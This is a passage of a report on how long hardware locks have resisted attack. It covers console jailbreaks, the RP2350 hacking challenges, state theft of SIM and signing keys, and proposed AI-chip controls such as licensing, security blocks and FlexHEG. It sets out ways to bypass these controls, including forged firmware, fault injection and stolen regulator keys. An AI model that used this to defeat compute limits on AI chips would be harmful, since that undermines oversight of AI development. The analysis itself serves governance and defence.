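Piracy was also less attractive on the Xbox One than on the Switch. Many Xbox One games were available on PCs, where they were easier to copy, while most of Nintendo's own games were not. A commenter under crtasm's forum post, *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, argued that this was why the console went unhacked for so long. The commenter offered no evidence, and another replied that the console would once have been an attractive target. Still, low demand for piracy probably delayed the hack by some years.

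American law also forbids breaking a console's lock, even on a machine you own, with a narrow exception for repairing the disc drive, according to *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (Hawking, 2026). Smartphones have a wider exemption. Hawking thinks the threat of legal action has helped to limit console hacking to a small group. A government that wanted to unlock AI chips on its own territory would not face that threat.

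AI chips would have few of these advantages. An unlocked console saves its owner the price of some games, whereas a leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and a large cluster costs billions. A regulator could copy developer mode by making licences for harmless work cheap and quick, which would leave honest companies with little reason to help find a bypass. Such licences would not satisfy a state that wants the computing the limit forbids.

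### Faster breaks on the newest consoles

Most console breaks have worked only on old software. Hackers would find a flaw, the manufacturer would patch it, and the hackers would spend months looking for another. Hawking points out that owners who wanted an unlocked console therefore had to stop installing updates, or buy an old one.

That delay has shortened on Sony's PlayStation 5, which went on sale in November 2020. At the end of September 2026, hackers released a jailbreak that worked on software as recent as July's. Barr (2026), in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End*, writes that it gave practically any PlayStation 5 free access to full game libraries. Sony responded in October with an update that owners had to install to use online features, and released another days later.

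Console owners have a continuing reason to accept patches because Sony can withhold online services from them, and expiring licences could give owners of AI chips a similar reason. But a patch can't undo copying that happened before its release, and a state could use a similar delay to finish a training run.

Hawking suspects that AI coding assistants have sped up the work on the PlayStation 5 but has no direct evidence. The evidence is stronger for Nintendo's Switch 2, released in June 2025. Mirchandani reported in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (October 2026) that someone had jailbroken it with help from OpenAI's Codex, although limitations remained. If AI can replace some of the expertise whose scarcity kept earlier consoles safe, the older records will overstate how long a similar lock would last today.

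### Raspberry Pi pays people to break its chip

All these dates depend on when somebody chose to look for weaknesses. Raspberry Pi, a British company known for small, cheap computers, tested its own lock more directly. In August 2024 it launched the RP2350, a chip for controlling electronic devices that costs about a dollar. The chip would run only software signed by the device's maker, and it had detectors for the electrical interference that attackers use to cause faults.

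Raspberry Pi stored a secret in the RP2350 chip's permanent memory and offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve it. Hackaday's *Can You Hack The RP2350?* gives the original deadline as 7 September, about a month after the start. Nobody had succeeded by then. The company doubled the prize and extended the contest to the end of the year. The final rules, in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024), opened it to almost anyone outside the company and a few sanctioned countries.

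The challenge went a month without a winner, but in late December an engineer, Aedan Cullen, presented a successful attack at a hackers' congress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi RP2350 Hacking Challenge may have been beaten*. In January Raspberry Pi announced that it had received four valid entries. It paid each winner the full $20,000, although the rules had promised only one prize.

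Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* stresses that all four attacks needed physical access to the chip. Their cost varied widely. Kévin Courdesses, an independent researcher, built a laser system on a limited budget, while the security company IOActive used specialised equipment for analysing chips and could so far read the secret only in part. Marius Muench of the University of Birmingham described several months of work with many dead ends.

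Raspberry Pi had also hired the security firm Hextree to examine the chip, and Hextree found a fifth weakness. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) later published all five in *Security through Transparency*. Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated its fault detectors and that laser attacks were cheaper and simpler than it had thought. Its engineers misjudged the detectors even though they had designed them for this kind of attacker, so a chipmaker's confidence in an untested defence is weak evidence that it will work.

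Owners of existing chips could reduce the risk from some of the attacks by changing settings, but the only remedy for two of them, including Cullen's, was a new chip. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced that chip at the end of July 2025, a little over six months after the results. The new version, A4, fixed four of the five weaknesses and added further defences to the boot ROM. It did not fix the weakness IOActive had found in the memory itself, but Raspberry Pi promised guidance on storing secrets more safely to address it.

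The company stopped making the original version and withdrew unsold stock from distributors. But it had already sold more than half a million of its own boards, and other manufacturers had put the chip into their products. Those chips kept their flaws, as the early Switches did.

The A4 version lasted almost 14 months. In September 2026 Ledger Donjon, the security team of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, recovered a secret from an A4 chip it had set up under the original challenge's rules. The team's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) puts the cost of the laboratory equipment at about $250,000 and notes that the attackers had to cut into the chip's packaging. August's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (2026) calls it impressive that such a simple chip took so much effort to break.

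That effort would stop most criminals but not a state, since $250,000 is only a quarter of the budget for an OC3 operation. The team could reuse its equipment but would have to prepare each chip by hand. The attack is therefore much more useful for stealing one model's weights than for removing a compute limit from 100,000 chips, unless all the chips share the secret.

A second contest, which began with the A4 launch, offered another $20,000 for using measurements of the chip's power use to extract the key that protects a device's software. After almost six months there was no winner. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* then made the task easier by removing one of the defences, and moved the deadline to 31 October 2026. One reader commented that the prize was far too small to attract people with the necessary skill. The chip had looked just as secure a month into the first contest,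 so the lack of a winner is weak evidence of what a well-funded team could do.

### Why some locks lasted months and one lasted years

| Lock | On sale | Public break | Time to break | Work needed on each device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia limiter, first version | February 2021 | March 2021, by Nvidia's mistake | 19 days | A download |
| Nvidia limiter, second version | May 2021 | August 2021 in part; May 2022 in full | 3 months; 12 months | A download |
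| RP2350, original | August 2024 | December 2024 | Under 5 months | Physical interference with the chip |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | Brief, cheap physical access |
| RP2350, A4 version | July 2025 | September 2026 | Almost 14 months | Opening the chip in a costly laboratory |
| Xbox One, original model | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12 years, 4 months | Changes to the circuit board |

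Defences against physical attack do not alone explain the Xbox One's lead. The RP2350 also had a boot ROM hardened against faults, and special detectors, but it was broken in less than five months. It was a much cheaper chip, and Microsoft's design was probably better. But Raspberry Pi also advertised a prize and published detailed documentation, while attackers of the Xbox One had no announced reward and had to work out how it functioned from very faint signals.

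Secrecy of that kind mainly delays outsiders. Lapsus$ stole proprietary data from Nvidia with far fewer resources than an intelligence service has. A state that obtained a chip's design files could skip much of the work that Gaasedelen had to do. Secrecy and low demand both helped the Xbox One's protections hold for 12 years, but they would delay such an attacker less.

Changing keys between versions and making an attacker modify every machine are more likely to help against states as well. Neither measure depends on the attacker lacking money or interest. Both limit how much one successful break gains, because the attacker has to repeat the work for each new version and on each new device. Nvidia's limiter had neither protection in practice, and once a working bypass existed, every miner with an affected card could get it the same day.

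## What states are publicly known to have done to trusted hardware

Academics, hobbyists and criminals carried out the attacks described so far, mostly with small teams and budgets. States have far more money and usually keep their successes secret, so the evidence comes mainly from leaked documents and victims' investigations. Three episodes give some idea of what states can do that other attackers cannot.

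### CIA-sponsored research on chip keys

The Intercept (2015) published top-secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for intercepting communications. They describe the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree, a secret annual conference that the CIA had sponsored since 2006. Its purpose was to help people trying to get round new security features.

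At the 2011 meeting, researchers from Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US government, gave two talks on Apple's A4 processor. The A4 had gone on sale a year earlier in the first iPad and the iPhone 4. Apple builds two keys into each processor. One is unique to the device, and Apple keeps no copy of it. The other, the group key, is the same in every device with that model of processor and encrypts essential system software.

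The researchers wanted the group key. One talk was about obtaining it without damaging the chip, by measuring the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions, and the other was about physically extracting it. They expected that getting the key from a single chip would let them decrypt the start-up code of every A4 device and search it for flaws. Apple limited the possible damage by giving each new processor a new group key, and by 2012 Sandia was presenting work on the next processor, the A5.

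The documents do not show how successful the work on Apple's encryption was, or whether American agencies used it. Researchers at the 2010 conference made a stronger claim about the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in some computers that stores encryption keys and guards against altered software. They said they could extract the keys of BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, which is designed to work with a TPM. If they were right, people working for the American government had defeated a commercial hardware protection by 2010, at least in a laboratory.

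These methods were not exotic. Raspberry Pi later offered the public $20,000 for extracting a key by measuring a chip's power use. The documents also show that ordinary patches were an obstacle. According to the summary of one 2011 talk, the intelligence agencies were "highly dependent on a very small number of security flaws", many of them public, which Apple eventually fixed.

The agencies did have steady funding. The Intercept also obtained the secret American intelligence budget, which shows that one project for defeating commercial security products received $35 million and had more than 200 staff in 2012. The project was due to develop new capabilities against 50 products by the end of 2013. An even split of one year's resources would give each product $700,000 and about four people, which is within the budget of an OC3 operation. Hard targets would have taken more than the average,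 and the project had other work too. Still, the figures suggest that a leading state routinely attacks large numbers of security products, not just a few top priorities.

### SIM keys stolen on their way to phone companies

A SIM card is a small chip that identifies a phone to its network and helps encrypt its calls. The card's maker puts a secret key on each card and sends a copy to the phone company, because both ends need the same key. Citing other Snowden documents, The Intercept (2015) reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had stolen such keys in bulk. One target was Gemalto, the largest manufacturer of SIM cards, which made about two billion a year for some 450 phone companies.

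The agencies obtained keys without attacking the cards. They searched the email of employees at card makers and phone companies, and collected files of keys as one company sent them to another. Many companies protected these files with weak encryption or none. In a two-week trial in early 2010, GCHQ obtained 85,000 keys from six email addresses. By June it had 300,000 keys for phones in Somalia, which was not on its list of interests. GCHQ also claimed to have planted malware on several of Gemalto's computers, and wrote on one slide that "we believe we have their entire network".

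With the keys, the agencies could decrypt calls they intercepted, including ones they had recorded earlier, without leaving a trace on the phone company's network. Extracting 300,000 keys from the cards themselves would have required obtaining and attacking each card separately.

Gemalto at first found no sign of the intrusion. Six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) accepted that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened" but disputed its scale. The company had noticed two sophisticated intrusions in 2010 without knowing who was behind them. It said they had reached only its office networks, which held no SIM keys, so they could not have led to a massive theft. It also said it had never supplied the Somali phone company. It read the documents as showing that only 38 of 1,719 exchanges of keys came from SIM suppliers, and argued that stolen keys would expose calls only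 on old 2G networks.

Outside experts were unconvinced. In The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2015), Ronald Prins of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT said that nobody could do a true forensic investigation of such a complex company in that time. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, rejected the claim about newer networks, saying that "No encryption mechanism stands up to key theft." Gemalto's point about Somalia does suggest that many of the keys came from other companies. But its records could hardly rule out theft by intruders who were good at leaving no trace, and a leaked key exposes the caller whichever company lost it.

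Secure key transfer did work as a defence, though only partly. GCHQ's automated collection failed against Pakistani networks, which were priority targets, and the agency suspected that they transferred keys more securely. Gemalto confirmed that it had used its secure transfer system with Pakistani operators at the time. However, GCHQ already had a store of keys from two Pakistani companies.

Gemalto decided not to sue, since its chief executive thought legal action against a state would be costly, slow and arbitrary. Deutsche Telekom, one of its customers, changed the encryption algorithms on its Gemalto cards.

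### A stolen Microsoft signing key

In the third episode, in May and June 2023, a group known as Storm-0558 used a stolen key to enter mailboxes at 22 organisations, including those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese state. The episode involved a cloud service, but the key worked much like an attestation key, because whoever held it could sign statements that distant computers would accept as genuine.

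Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced keys of this type by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it valid for business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

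The State Department raised the alarm on 16 June, and Microsoft had shut the group out by the end of the month. How the group got the key is still unclear. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider stealing the key as it was created to a quantum computer breaking the encryption. In *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), Microsoft first said that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory, which the group had reached through an engineer's account. In March 2024 it added that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but still thought operational errors were the most likely cause. When the Board completed its review that month, Microsoft could not say how or when the key had been stolen.

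The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, because other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It recommended storing keys in isolated hardware, replacing them frequently and automatically, and limiting how many customers each key covers. It also recommended that companies log all access to keys and check each token (the signed pass that opens an account) against a record of those they had issued.

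The group had probably stolen an issuer's keys before. The Board cites industry evidence linking the group to a 2011 attack on the security company RSA. The attackers stole secret keys behind SecurID, a system that generated login codes for tens of millions of users.

Microsoft has since moved its signing keys into hardware security modules, devices built to hold keys, and now replaces them automatically. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the service that signs for consumer accounts now runs in confidential virtual machines. Microsoft says that about 95 percent of the machines that sign for business accounts have also moved to confidential computing. Microsoft is therefore relying on this technology against a group it suspects of working for a state. This use is more promising than protecting weights on a customer's server, because Microsoft owns the machines and guards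 the buildings. An intruder will probably have to come in through software, which is the kind of attack that enclaves are meant to stop.

### Ways round the chip

In the Gemalto and Microsoft cases, the attackers took keys from companies that issued or handled them, and there is no sign that they had to break a chip. The Intercept quotes the cryptographer Adi Shamir's maxim: "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." Stealing from companies is also the biggest difference between the known state operations and academic work. University researchers cannot lawfully break into a chipmaker's network or read its engineers' email, so their long record of attacks on SGX and SEV does not include these methods.

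Controls on AI chips would create several issuers whose keys a state might want to steal. The chipmaker would hold the keys that sign firmware and certify attestation keys, and under offline licensing a regulator would hold the key that signs licences. A state that stole the regulator's key could license all its chips without opening any of them.

Recovering from the theft of a licence-signing key could be harder than Microsoft's recovery was. Microsoft ran the servers that checked the forged tokens, so it could make those servers reject the stolen key within days. Under offline licensing, each chip checks licences itself. Chips already sold would keep accepting forged licences unless the designers provide a secure way to replace the public key on each chip and a way to make owners accept the replacement.

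AI chips can avoid the particular weakness of SIM cards by using public-key signatures. Whoever checks a signature does not need the secret key, so the maker has no reason to send its customers files of secret keys. But if the maker creates the keys in its factory and puts them on the chips, the factory becomes a target.

A state could also compromise a supplier's tools. In 2012 Sandia's researchers said they had altered Xcode, the program most developers use to write apps for Apple devices, so that it could put surveillance backdoors into any app made with it. The Intercept found no explanation of how the agencies would get developers to use the altered version. Chip designers also depend on software tools, and compromising those is one way a state could plant the production-wide backdoor that Ansari worries about.

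A state can also tamper with equipment on its way to a buyer. RAND lists attacks on the equipment an organisation uses as a type of supply-chain attack, and cites press reports that American agencies planned to place millions of implants, some of them physical. Tampering with deliveries is more relevant to protecting weights than to limiting compute. A state that wants to remove a limit on its own chips already has the chips, but one that wants a company's weights could alter a server before the company receives it.

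### How feasible RAND's experts thought such attacks were

RAND's 2024 study of model weights lists 38 types of attack and rates how feasible each would be, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for attackers at each level from OC1 to OC5. The ratings draw on interviews with 32 experts, six of them government specialists in national security. Each rating represents the likelihood that a single operation would bring the attacker closer to the weights of an average technology company. If an attack targets a specific defence, such as physical hardware security, the rating assumes that the company has that defence.

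RAND rates eight types of attack, about a fifth of its list, as likely infeasible for criminals (a rating of 1 for OC1 to OC3) but likely feasible for states (a higher rating for OC4 or OC5). States' advantage seems to come more from using common methods with more people, more patience and better preparation than from having methods of their own. The thefts of SIM keys and of Microsoft's key both seem to fit a type that RAND calls "access to secret material undermining a protocol".

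RAND points out that a low rating for one operation can still mean a high risk overall. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success and 20 attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64 percent. Real attempts on the same chip are not independent, since a good defence may stop all of them for the same reason. But a chip sold worldwide would face attempts by several states over several years.

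The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains and the recruitment of insiders, and especially about side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as power use or timing. The ratings are therefore least certain for the attacks that matter most to controls on AI chips. RAND describes each rating as a rough centre of expert opinion, so the ratings don't show how far apart the answers were.

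The experts disagreed even more about defence. Some thought that the protections RAND had designed against OC3 attackers would be enough against any attacker. Others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that organisations could not yet achieve the security needed against OC5.

The optimists' view is hard to reconcile with the Microsoft case, although the Board blamed avoidable mistakes for that theft. The pessimists' view is harder to test. Secure transfers stopped GCHQ's collection in Pakistan, and Apple's patches closed flaws that were useful to the agencies. But the collection in Pakistan was automated and cheap, so its failure is weak evidence of what GCHQ could have done with an OC5 team and a billion dollars.

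RAND mostly assumes in its ratings that the thief is foreign. It warns that companies would find protection significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically.

### What stays secret

| Episode | When it happened | When it became public | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on Apple and TPM chips | 2010–2012 | March 2015 | Snowden's leak |
| Theft of SIM keys | 2010–2011 | February 2015 | Snowden's leak |
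| Use of Microsoft's signing key | From May 2023; date of theft unknown | July 2023 | A customer's own alert |

With slightly worse luck, the public might not know about any of these three episodes. Two are known only because one person leaked documents. The State Department detected the third because it had paid Microsoft for extra logging and written its own rule to search the logs. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion, and only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims.

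The sample is also skewed toward American and British operations, because Snowden had access to American and British files. Christopher Soghoian, then of the American Civil Liberties Union, told The Intercept that Chinese, Russian and Israeli researchers could quite likely find the same flaws in Apple's products. The leaked documents describe chips from about 15 years ago, so they are a poor guide to how well current chips would resist attack, but the agencies have also had those 15 years to improve. Some of the slides may be exaggerated, since their authors were reporting successes to colleagues.

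None of the three episodes involved breaking an enclave. Even if no such case ever became public, that would prove little about whether states have broken one. A state that attacked SGX or SEV-SNP on its own servers would keep quiet, and attacks such as Foreshadow and Battering RAM leave little or no trace for a customer to find. RAND notes that most advanced state-backed groups go undetected for years, and that states have developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

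The lack of public reports is not evidence of secret successes either. Until recently, enclaves held few of the secrets that states most wanted, and a state has little reason to attack an enclave if it can steal the data before it enters the enclave or take a key from the key's issuer. Model weights could change that, because they are valuable and developers may come to rely on enclaves to protect them.

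A leading state can presumably repeat any published attack on a machine that lacks a fix, so academic research sets a minimum for what such a state can do. How much more it could do to the chips themselves is unknown. Its ability to steal from the companies that make the chips and hold their keys is better documented, and an estimate based only on how long chips have resisted attack would leave out that risk.

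## Proposed controls for AI chips and how they differ from what was broken

Three detailed designs for limiting what an AI chip can do without permission are meant to avoid many of these failures. One adds expiring licences to existing chips through firmware, another builds thousands of small locks into new chips, and the third seals the chip in an enclosure with a second processor that supervises it. James Petrie wrote or co-wrote the main papers on all three, so the claims about their strength come largely from one small group.

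### Licences that expire, enforced by firmware

Under offline licensing, a chip counts its work against a signed licence and stops when the allowance runs out. In the version that *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* proposes, firmware checks the licence, counts the work and stops the chip. Each time the chip starts, it first verifies that the manufacturer signed this firmware. The paper's example licence covers a million billion clock cycles, or about six days at two billion cycles a second.

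Nvidia's public documentation implies that the H100 already has the most important security features for this. The paper estimates that a proof of concept would take three months of work and a more robust version six. It describes the job as probably simpler than building Nvidia's 2021 mining limiter, because the firmware does not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

Licence expiry is mainly meant to deal with owners who refuse patches. Intel and AMD can make unpatched machines fail attestation, but that doesn't matter to an owner who doesn't need to pass it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each licence specify the oldest firmware it will work with. Owners would then have to install the fix or lose the use of their chips when their current licence ran out.

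How quickly this works depends on the length of the licence. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a fix for three months. Weekly licences would cut that to a week, but they would hurt honest owners whose updates arrived late, and the median wait for SGX fixes was 52 days. Owners could also save up licences to use after the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could refuse to issue more until the chip provided signed proof that it had used its old ones.

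Everything in this design depends on the firmware, so forged updates like the ones Google's researchers loaded on AMD processors would defeat all of it at once. A faulty release from the manufacturer could do similar damage. The paper warns that owners could exploit a vulnerable version indefinitely on any chip that had not been updated to a later one. Nvidia's accidental release of an unlocked driver shows that such mistakes happen even when a company has a strong interest in avoiding them.

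The design also does little to stop physical attacks. Electrical faults can make some chips accept unsigned firmware, and the breaks of the Xbox One and the RP2350 show that determined attackers can cause such faults even in hardened chips. The paper acknowledges this exposure but says such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which also recommends firmware controls, describes them as a supplement to export controls that would reduce the number of working smuggled chips, and says that they "are not intended to achieve perfect security".

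### Thousands of small locks inside the chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the licence check over the whole chip. The chip would contain thousands of security blocks, small circuits that each control a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data.

A block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip is switched on. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the regulator. The regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse it or copy it to another chip. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, and the chip's results become useless.

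Each block needs nearly 40,000 transistors, mainly because checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates. Ten thousand blocks would contain about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

This design addresses the single point of failure in several earlier locks. One flaw in the boot ROM let attackers unlock a Nintendo Switch, and one faulty signature check let them load forged microcode on an AMD processor. With this design, an attacker would have to bypass thousands of separate circuits without damaging the functions they control. The blocks also treat everything outside themselves as untrusted, including the chip's firmware, so forged firmware would not remove the limit.

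The main version of the security block holds no secret either. Foreshadow, SGAxe and TEE.fail did their worst damage by extracting attestation keys. The block needs only the regulator's public key, which an attacker would gain nothing by extracting.

But thousands of copies of a circuit also have the same flaws. If researchers found a way to defeat one block without physical interference, the same method might work on all of them, and no update could repair circuits fixed in the silicon. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different kinds of block in each chip, including some that use other cryptographic methods and some that use no cryptography. That would limit the damage from one bad design, though each extra design needs its own testing.

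Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough, because experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that resisting electrical faults and side channels takes extra circuitry. This is a reasonable objection to the estimate, but it probably doesn't rule out the design, because even if every block were four times as large, 10,000 of them would use only about 2 percent of an H100's transistors. Side channels also matter less for a block with no secret to leak, although some of the alternative blocks would store secrets.

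The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret, non-governmental project with a budget of perhaps $1 billion that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. RAND allows the same budget for an OC5 operation, but this project would lack a state's legal cover and access to chip designers. Petrie treats an openly hostile state as the "ambitious" case. Petrie also warns that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate work.

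### FlexHEG: a supervised chip in a sealed enclosure

The third design, FlexHEG (for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), deals more directly with physical access. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing the AI chip and all its memory with a guarantee processor, a small separate computer through which the chip's data and instructions pass. The guarantee processor can check what the chip is doing, sign statements about it, and encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. It can also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that exceeds a set amount of computation.

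Sensors in the enclosure monitor for intrusion. One common type is a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties change when someone damages it. If the sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign statements. It can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

Erasing the secrets may be enough to protect model weights, but not to enforce a compute limit, because an owner who wants an unrestricted chip would accept losing the keys if the chip still ran. Petrie and Aarne therefore say that a device meant to enforce rules in future has to disable the chip before anyone can remove the rules.

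The enclosure addresses memory-interposer attacks by containing the memory. TEE.fail also exposed a problem in Nvidia's confidential computing, where a customer relied on the host for evidence about which GPU was in the server. FlexHEG avoids this problem because its guarantee processor carries the chip's traffic and can therefore identify the chip it is supervising. Like the licensing scheme, FlexHEG can force updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device might stop working unless its owner installed new firmware about every three months.

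Like the systems that were broken, FlexHEG relies on complicated protected software, and an attacker could exploit bugs in it without opening the enclosure. Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne consider a state that openly breaks a treaty and assigns thousands of technical experts to find flaws. If the experts found one in the software, the state might be able to use it on every chip it owned.

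Protecting owners also makes mistakes harder to fix. Countries may be reluctant to buy chips that others can switch off, so the designers discuss guaranteeing a minimum level of service that no update could take away. If that minimum version had a flaw, nobody could patch it without the owner's cooperation. Nintendo similarly could not patch a flaw in the Switches it had already sold.

Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible". They add that early versions may have to compromise on security, and that a very high standard of physical protection could take several years to achieve.

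### The record of sealed modules in banking

Banks have used tamper-responding enclosures for decades, in the hardware security modules that help protect customers' PINs. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes early modules as processors in strong metal boxes that erased their secrets when someone opened the lid. Attackers got past the lid, and later the epoxy resin that makers added, so IBM began surrounding the electronics with sensing wires.

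The IBM 4758, the leading module of the early 2000s, had a sensing mesh and detectors for cold and radiation. It was the first commercial product to reach level 4, the highest level of the US government's FIPS 140 standard for such devices.

The mesh held up well. In November 2001, the Cambridge researchers knew of no physical attack on the 4758. Anderson writes in *Security Engineering* that he and his students put a lot of effort into attacking it from 2000 to 2005. According to *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Anderson's analysis found that it gave good security against physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne counted four level-4 devices on the market in April 2025, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them, which is a much better record than that of SGX or SEV.

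The modules' software did worse. In 2001 the University of Cambridge team extracted all the keys belonging to IBM's cash-machine software from a 4758 without opening the enclosure. The attack required an insider with one particular permission, about 20 minutes with the module, a $995 circuit board and two days of computing. IBM had corrected the software by February 2002, and Arnold (2002), an IBM employee, wrote that there were no reported attacks using the method.

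A more serious case followed in 2019, when researchers at Ledger found 14 vulnerabilities in another company's module. Ledger's *Improving the old fashioned bank security standards* (2019) states that a remote attacker could have used them to steal secret keys. According to the researchers' summary, reproduced in Schneier's *Hacking Hardware Security Modules*, the vendor was a common supplier to major banks and cloud companies, and the researchers could install a backdoor that survived a firmware update. They worked with the vendor to fix the flaws. The module had a level 3 certificate, according to Sophos' *Researchers crack digital safe using HSM flaw* (2019), and devices at that level should erase their secrets when they detect a physical attack. This protection didn't help because the attack could be carried out remotely.

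If FlexHEG followed this pattern, its enclosure would hold for years against everyone except states, and the first public break would exploit its software. The guarantee processor would probably need more complicated software than a bank's module does, because it has to analyze AI workloads spread over many chips.

An enclosure for AI chips would also be harder to build. A current Nvidia chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to cross the boundary meant to keep intruders out. The enclosure's sensors also have to detect attacks while tolerating normal changes in the environment, a "dilemma" described in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022). A false alarm in a FlexHEG device could destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars, whereas a bank can reload a module's keys from a backup after a false alarm.

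Many sensors need a battery to keep working when the power is off. Obermaier and Immler (2018) point out in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that batteries make devices harder to store and ship, and that the low power available limits how sensitively the devices can detect tampering. They prefer enclosures whose physical irregularities supply the key, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key without a battery. O'Gara and colleagues recommend exploring this approach for AI chips. Petrie and Aarne note that reading such a key may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks unless the device also has active sensors.

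Repairs are another problem. Anderson recalls that many weaknesses of 1980s bank modules involved maintenance engineers' access, which manufacturers later addressed. AI hardware fails often. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. Petrie and Aarne would rather never reopen an enclosure, and suggest including spare chips so that a sealed group could keep working after a few had failed.

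The banking record is least informative about attacks by states. Banks keep their modules in their own buildings and want them to work, whereas a state that owned FlexHEG chips could take them apart in its own laboratories. Official confidence is also a poor guide. Anderson and Kuhn, in *Tamper Resistance*, report that a device was vulnerable even though a government signals agency had called it "the most secure processor generally available". Petrie and Aarne themselves conclude that states can likely compromise the best current enclosures. They find it hard to estimate the cost of compromising each additional device, which matters most for a compute limit.

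### Stolen keys and compromised suppliers

None of the three designs can distinguish a genuine licence from one that a thief has signed with the regulator's key. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how institutions might govern AI agents with licences of this kind, treats whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority. The usual proposal is to split that authority, for example by requiring two thirds of a group of regulators to sign each licence. A state would then have to steal keys from several institutions, which is harder, but the NSA and GCHQ collected SIM keys from many companies at once.

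The designs differ more in how they could recover from a key theft. In the firmware scheme, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the chipmaker can replace it with an update. But an owner who has the stolen private key can sign licences for the old firmware and never install the update. Petrie's main security blocks have the public key wired into the silicon, where nobody can change it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, much as Apple changed its group key with each new processor, so that one stolen key would unlock only some of the chips.

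The firmware scheme has a second key to protect, the chipmaker's signing key, because anyone who has it could produce firmware with no licence check. A corrupt employee might do this without stealing the key. The security blocks do not depend on firmware, and FlexHEG could require several parties to approve each update.

A compromised supplier is a problem for all three. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. Petrie and Aarne would also publish the guarantee processor's design, and might use processors from several manufacturers that check one another's results. These measures should catch a crude backdoor, but are less likely to catch a weakness planted in the approved design and disguised as an ordinary mistake. Petrie and Aarne warn that states subject to a treaty might help design the devices that monitor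 them, and could introduce flaws of this sort that are very hard to rule out.

### How close the designs are to use

Ansari reviewed the published literature in 2026 and rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The deployable ones, such as cloud companies' billing records, physical inspections and export controls, mostly observe computing or restrict it by administrative means. Ansari rates on-chip metering, hardware off-switches and FlexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari rates two other mechanisms as speculative: chips with built-in limits on networking, and training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically.

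Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. One reason for caution is out of date, since Ansari assumes that Nvidia's confidential computing works on only one GPU at a time, and Blackwell servers can now protect several together. Ansari's stronger reason is that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encryption alone would take about 3 percent of an H100's computing power for the fast links between GPUs and 11 percent for its main memory.

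| Control | Estimated development time | Estimated time to spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | Up to a year, including deployment | Through updates to existing chips | *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* |
| On-chip metering | 18 months to 4 years | A further 4 years | CNAS, repeated by Ansari |
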